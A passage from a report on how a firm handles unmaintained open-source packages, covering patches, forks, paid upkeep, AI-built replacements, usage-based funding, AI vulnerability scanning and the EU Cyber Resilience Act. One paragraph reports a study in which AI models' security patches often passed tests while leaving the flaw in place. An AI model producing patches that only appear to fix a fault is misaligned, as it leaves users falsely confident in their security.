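| Pay a maintainer | About $21,000 a year for one day a week | Weeks to months | Finding and managing the person | Nobody can transfer the publish rights |
| Have AI write a replacement | Little for writing, much more for checking and upkeep | Days for a first version, longer to check it | Everything the maintainer used to do | Faults that no one outside the firm looks for |

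The speeds are rough judgements, and both dollar figures rest on labour costs from a Linux Foundation survey.

### Patches and forks

To carry a patch, the insurer keeps downloading the old resizer and has its build system apply a few changed lines each time. This is quickest when a fix already exists, as it did for the retired request package. The resizer keeps its old version number, so the scanner will still raise the alert, and somebody has to record why the insurer is ignoring it. If another package brought in the resizer, the insurer must also make its installation program use the patched copy.

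An AI agent can write the patch, but somebody who knows the code should check it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws under varying instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Newer models may do better, and ordinary flaws are easier to patch than these six. Still, a patch that passes the tests could give the insurer a false sense of safety, so the reviewer should look for other ways to reach the same fault.

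A fork is a bigger commitment, because the firm takes over its own copy of the whole package. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey from November 2025 with 567 usable responses. The average organisation maintained 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each per release cycle. The Linux Foundation puts the total at 5,160 hours per cycle, or $258,000, which is $3,000 per fork at $50 an hour. Hours per cycle ranged from 147 at organisations with fewer than 250 employees to 11,152 at those with more than 5,000.

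Much of this work is merging the original project's new releases into the private copy. An unattended package has no new releases, so its fork might need far fewer than 60 hours in a quiet year, but it could need many more in a bad one because the firm has to judge every fault report itself.

The survey report recommends contributing changes back to the original project so that everyone shares the upkeep. This is sensible advice for an active project, but an unmaintained one has nobody to accept the changes. The insurer could instead publish its fork under a new name. Other firms might then help maintain it, and they would also start sending the insurer their bug reports.

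### Switching packages or paying for upkeep

The work of switching depends almost entirely on how much of the application uses the old package. It can mean changing one imported name, as for one of Miller's interviewees, or a nine-month migration, as for the medical-device company that used Ingress NGINX. The insurer's resizer is a good candidate because probably only one upload page uses it. Before switching, the insurer should check whether anyone answers reports at the new package, or it may have to switch again in two years.

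Extended support suits a firm that can't switch quickly. A supplier such as HeroDevs, which sells a patched version of Ingress NGINX, takes over the fixes for a fee while the firm plans its move. The insurer can compare a quotation with the $3,000 per fork, although a supplier that spreads the work over many customers should be able to charge less than each would spend alone. Ingress NGINX clearly has enough customers to make support worthwhile for a supplier, but an obscure photo resizer may not.

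Firms can also pay maintainers directly. Kunz describes curl's sponsorship tiers in *Open-source developers are working themselves sick on AI bugs*. Elastic, a gold sponsor, gives between $500 and $1,000 a month, and Airbnb gives between $100 and $500. At $50 an hour, Elastic's money would cover 10 to 20 hours of work a month. Sponsors generally get no promise that anyone will fix their particular problems. Companies that want that promise can buy a support contract from wolfSSL, which uses the income from such customers to employ Daniel Stenberg full time on curl.

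One day a week of a maintainer's time comes to 416 hours a year, or about $21,000 at the same hourly rate. A good specialist may well charge more. Paying works best while a maintainer is still around but overloaded, as Lasse Collin was at xz. If the maintainer has gone, the insurer can hire a capable stranger, but that person needs publish rights to release the fix under the package's own name. Some maintainers have also had enough and don't want to be paid to continue.

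### When an AI agent writes the replacement

Asking an agent for a new photo resizer looks like the cheapest way out, because a first version might take an afternoon. Malo and colleagues list the costs a customer takes on by building software instead of buying it. Over T months, with steady monthly costs, their formula becomes

Cost of building = B + V + M + T(h + m) + λF

B is the cost of implementing the software, V of verifying that it works, and M of migrating to it. Each month adds hosting, h, and maintenance, m. The last term, λF, is the expected cost of failure. An invented example for the resizer over five years, in working days, might look like this:

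| Term | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Implement (B) | An agent writes it, a programmer supervises | 2 |
| Verify (V) | Tests with damaged and malicious pictures | 10 |
| Migrate (M) | Connect it to the claims page | 3 |
| Host (h) | It runs inside the existing application | 0 |
| Maintain (m) | Half a day a month for 60 months | 30 |
| Expected failure (λF) | A 10% chance of an incident that costs 100 days | 10 |
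| Total | | 55 |

If the agent reduced implementation time to zero, the total would fall only from 55 days to 53. If agents also halved the verification and maintenance, it would fall to 33. The saving therefore depends mainly on how well agents do the work after the first version, and Malo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether agents lower the cost of that work. The insurer's own staff would be the resizer's only maintainers, so no outside users would report faults in it and no public advisories would warn the staff about them.

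Malo and colleagues designed the formula for customers who might stop paying for a commercial product. Replacing an open-source package saves no subscription fee, so the replacement has to be a better choice than a patch, a fork or another free package. A fork of the old resizer at least starts from code that people have already used on millions of pictures.

The Craft suite, the AI-built set of 12 free applications, suggests how much work can remain after the code is written. Its developers produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work. According to their own roadmaps, the median application is 50% ready for real use.

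Some companies already choose to build software rather than buy it. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could help build it internally. The survey didn't establish whether the software built in-house worked well or who maintains it now. Large firms may have little time for that maintenance. The Open Source Initiative reports that 60% of survey respondents at companies with more than 5,000 employees spend at least half their time on maintenance, production problems and bug fixes.

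Replacing a forty-line function that compares two lists makes good sense. A programmer can read the whole replacement in a few minutes, outsiders can't send it anything dangerous, and the firm permanently removes a dependency. A resizer that opens strangers' files is close to the worst candidate for replacement because those files could be dangerous.

### How far $7.7 billion goes

A firm can repair its own copy of a package, but many other firms may be doing the same work on theirs. Shared funding would avoid this duplication. Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time. In the model of Koren and colleagues, the number of new projects holds up only if 84% of maintainers' income doesn't depend on how much their software is used.

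The two figures can't be compared directly because nobody knows the total value of what maintainers earn from direct engagement, including reputation and job offers. If all of the $7.7 billion counts as independent income, it would make up at least 84% of the total as long as those earnings are worth less than about $1.5 billion a year. Open source as a whole might reach that share. The economists' doubts about funding are more convincing when applied to particular projects.

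An employer pays staff to work on the software it cares about, so an engineer assigned to the Linux kernel doesn't help maintain a photo resizer in npm. Many paid contributors also add features their employers want and leave the maintenance to someone else. The $7.7 billion figure measures what organisations spend, which can be quite different from what maintainers need.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that writing the widely used open source code once would cost $4.15 billion. Organisations contribute nearly twice that every year. The estimates cover different sets of software, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that where the contributions go may matter more than their total.

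The Linux Foundation argues that firms should contribute more because it pays. Respondents to its survey said they got back 2.5 times what they put into open source, and 4.8 times for contributions to foundations. These are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation is itself a foundation that depends on company members. Its figures for what firms spend by not cooperating are somewhat more persuasive, since hours of work are easier to estimate than benefits. Forks are one such cost. Another is internal workarounds, which 49% of respondents build when a project doesn't plan to provide a feature or fix, at an average of $670,000 a year.

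### Paying maintainers by use

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source". A company that runs a coding agent can track which packages the agent installs, so it could report audited usage totals, set aside part of its subscription revenue and divide it among maintainers according to use. Maintainers would then benefit again when people use their packages through an agent. The economists say the technology already exists and AI companies mainly need to coordinate. Coordination may be the hard part, because a company that paid alone would have higher costs than its rivals.

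Hackaday objects that about 80% of artists on Spotify are rarely played and earn practically nothing, and it expects the same for open source packages. Tests of recent agents only weakly support its reasoning about training data, but package use could still be very unequal.

Suppose AI companies pay $10 million a year to 10,000 packages. In a steep distribution, use is inversely proportional to rank, so the 100th package has a hundredth of the top package's use. In a gentler one, use is inversely proportional to the square root of rank, so the 100th package has a tenth. The steep distribution is close to what Koren and colleagues found for GitHub stars across all starred projects. The gentler one matches the value they chose for their model, taken from the most popular projects.

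| Package's rank by use | Yearly payment, steep | Yearly payment, gentler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,022,000 | $50,400 |
| 100 | $10,200 | $5,040 |
| 1,000 | $1,020 | $1,590 |
| 5,000 | $204 | $712 |
| 10,000 | $102 | $504 |

The top 100 packages would receive 53% of the money in the steep case and 9% in the gentler one. In both cases, at least half of the maintainers would get less than $750 a year, so Hackaday is right about most projects at this level of funding. For the 1,000th package to receive $50,000, the fund would have to grow to about $490 million a year in the steep case and $314 million in the gentler one. Either amount is at most about 6% of what organisations already contribute.

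The economists' goal for the scheme is also more modest than the objection implies. The payments are meant to replace what maintainers lost to AI agents, and can do that even if most projects still earn little. In the economists' model, a maintainer's reward was already proportional to the number of users before agents arrived, so little-used projects earned little then too.

For a firm worried about its dependencies, what gets counted matters more. If AI companies paid only for packages that an agent selects, the transitive dependencies, which make up most of a typical application, would get nothing. If they paid for every package installed, the maintainers of fast-deep-equal and other finished helpers would receive some of the largest sums for almost no work. A complicated file parser with a tenth of the installations would get a tenth of the money but need far more maintenance.

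People would also try to inflate their counts. Shen and Sood raised packages' downloads with a simple script, even with no money to gain. Auditors would need to catch people who set up agents to install their own packages repeatedly.

A payment based on use also wouldn't oblige anyone to answer a bug report. The owner of an unmaintained package could keep collecting it for years. A smaller fixed fee, paid only while somebody responds to security reports and can release a fix, would address a firm's risk more directly. But it would do less to restore the reward for starting new projects, which the economists want to protect.

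### Whether self-interest is enough

Julian Gericke of LSD Open told TechCentral that much of the market has an interest in open source "thriving and not imploding". He expects mature projects to become more valuable as AI-built ones multiply, which gives companies a reason to invest in them. He adds that AI products use open-source code to carry out tasks as well as for training. AI companies therefore have a reason to keep that code maintained, even if they have to build AI tools to do it.

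Firms have a real interest in keeping a package maintained, but that interest is often divided among so many firms that none has enough reason to act alone. Suppose a package costs €20,000 a year to maintain and is used by 1,000 firms, each of which would lose an average of €500 a year if maintenance stopped. Together they would lose €500,000 a year, far more than the maintenance costs. But no single firm would spend €20,000 to avoid losing €500, and each would be happy to let another pay. Splitting the bill equally would cost each firm €20, but somebody would have to organise 1,000 firms that may not know they use the package.

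For a cloud company that runs Linux on a million machines, however, one safer or better-performing release can repay many salaries. Gericke's argument is therefore strongest for large, visible projects with a few heavy users. Kunz found only 23 company sponsors on curl's list in 2026, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft were all absent. But wolfSSL's customers pay for Stenberg's job, and their names are not public, so some of those four companies could be among them.

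Ingress NGINX is the hardest case for Gericke to explain. A great many companies relied on it, and its maintainers asked publicly for help, but hardly anyone offered, and companies ended up spending money to move away from it instead.

### What AI companies gave in 2026

Gericke's prediction about tools came true within eight months. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which searches enrolled projects for security flaws for free. Anthropic's staff had been checking its models' findings by hand before reporting them, but had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Enrolled projects receive the model's findings without that check.

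This gets reports to maintainers faster, but leaves the checking to them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) classed 80% of the scanner's reports to curl as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. The difference is partly because the project had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

The lead developer of Radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, had a different experience. He maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone, as a hobby (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). OSS Scanner sent him 372 reports at one in the morning. He was impressed and spotted no false positives. But even at an hour each, the reports would take more than nine working weeks, and the project's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

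Finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's wider effort to find flaws in important software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September, findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15.

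VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its author is openly sceptical of Glasswing. The count of 217 fixes is also surely too low. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and pancake mentions that a single Firefox release contained 271 fixes for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Many of the findings also can't have reached a maintainer yet, because Anthropic's staff had checked so few of them. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 6% of the findings.

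Anthropic has also worked on preventing flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic researchers and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input up to a set size could cause a crash.

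The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While working on them, Claude found hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Maintainers should find a proposed fix with a proof much easier to trust than a long report, though someone still has to accept the fix and release a new version.

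A firm that uses one of the 123 libraries shouldn't assume that the whole library is safe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 particular ways into the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. The insurer's servers very probably use another type of processor and so run a different compiled program. The proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers, and the next release of a library will need a new proof.

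AI companies also gave money, but publicity seems to have influenced which projects received it. Google's AI Studio team sponsored Tailwind after its well-publicised layoffs, while Kunz did not find OpenAI or Anthropic among curl's sponsors.

Help of this kind mostly goes to projects that are already well known. The 123 libraries all came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page lists similar criteria for its service, including a project's age, stars, number of users and how often it is updated. A small helper with millions of dependents could qualify because it is so widely used, and Radare2 shows that a one-person project can be accepted. But a maintainer has to apply, and the service is intended for projects that can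 already keep up with reports of serious flaws. An unattended package has no one to apply for it, and if it were scanned anyway, nobody would be there to fix the flaws.

Such packages need someone with publish rights and some paid hours. AI companies could fund a team that takes over widely used packages after their maintainers leave, with the registries' agreement. Coding agents would make the team more productive, since many of these packages are short and need only an occasional release. The team would have to vet its hires very carefully, because publish rights to hundreds of old packages would be very valuable to an attacker.

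### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives some firms a legal reason to deal with unattended packages. It covers manufacturers who sell hardware or software products in the EU, wherever they are based. A manufacturer that puts an open source package in a product is responsible for the package's security as part of that product. Volunteers who publish packages without any commercial activity have no duties under the act.

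The manufacturer must take care in choosing components, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written with the maintainer. It must also keep an SBOM and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If the maintainer never replies, the manufacturer would still have to address the flaw at its own expense, using one of the remedies in the first table.

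Only a small part of this applied by December 2026:

| Date in the Act | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties, including care over components, security updates and the SBOM |

The reporting duty requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and fuller details within 72 hours. The duty also covers products it sold before the Act took full effect. A firm that doesn't know which of its products contain a hijacked or vulnerable package will find those deadlines very hard to meet. From December 2027, a manufacturer that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its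 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act could help maintainers, because many manufacturers will have to write fixes and share them. It could also add to their work, since each manufacturer that finds a flaw must report it to the maintainer, and a popular package may be in thousands of products. If a package has no maintainer, the duty to share a fix achieves little unless someone can release it. The SBOM must list at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply while omitting the transitive ones.

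The insurer's claims page would generally fall outside the Act because the insurer runs it as a service rather than selling it as a product, but a claims app that customers install on their phones could well be covered.
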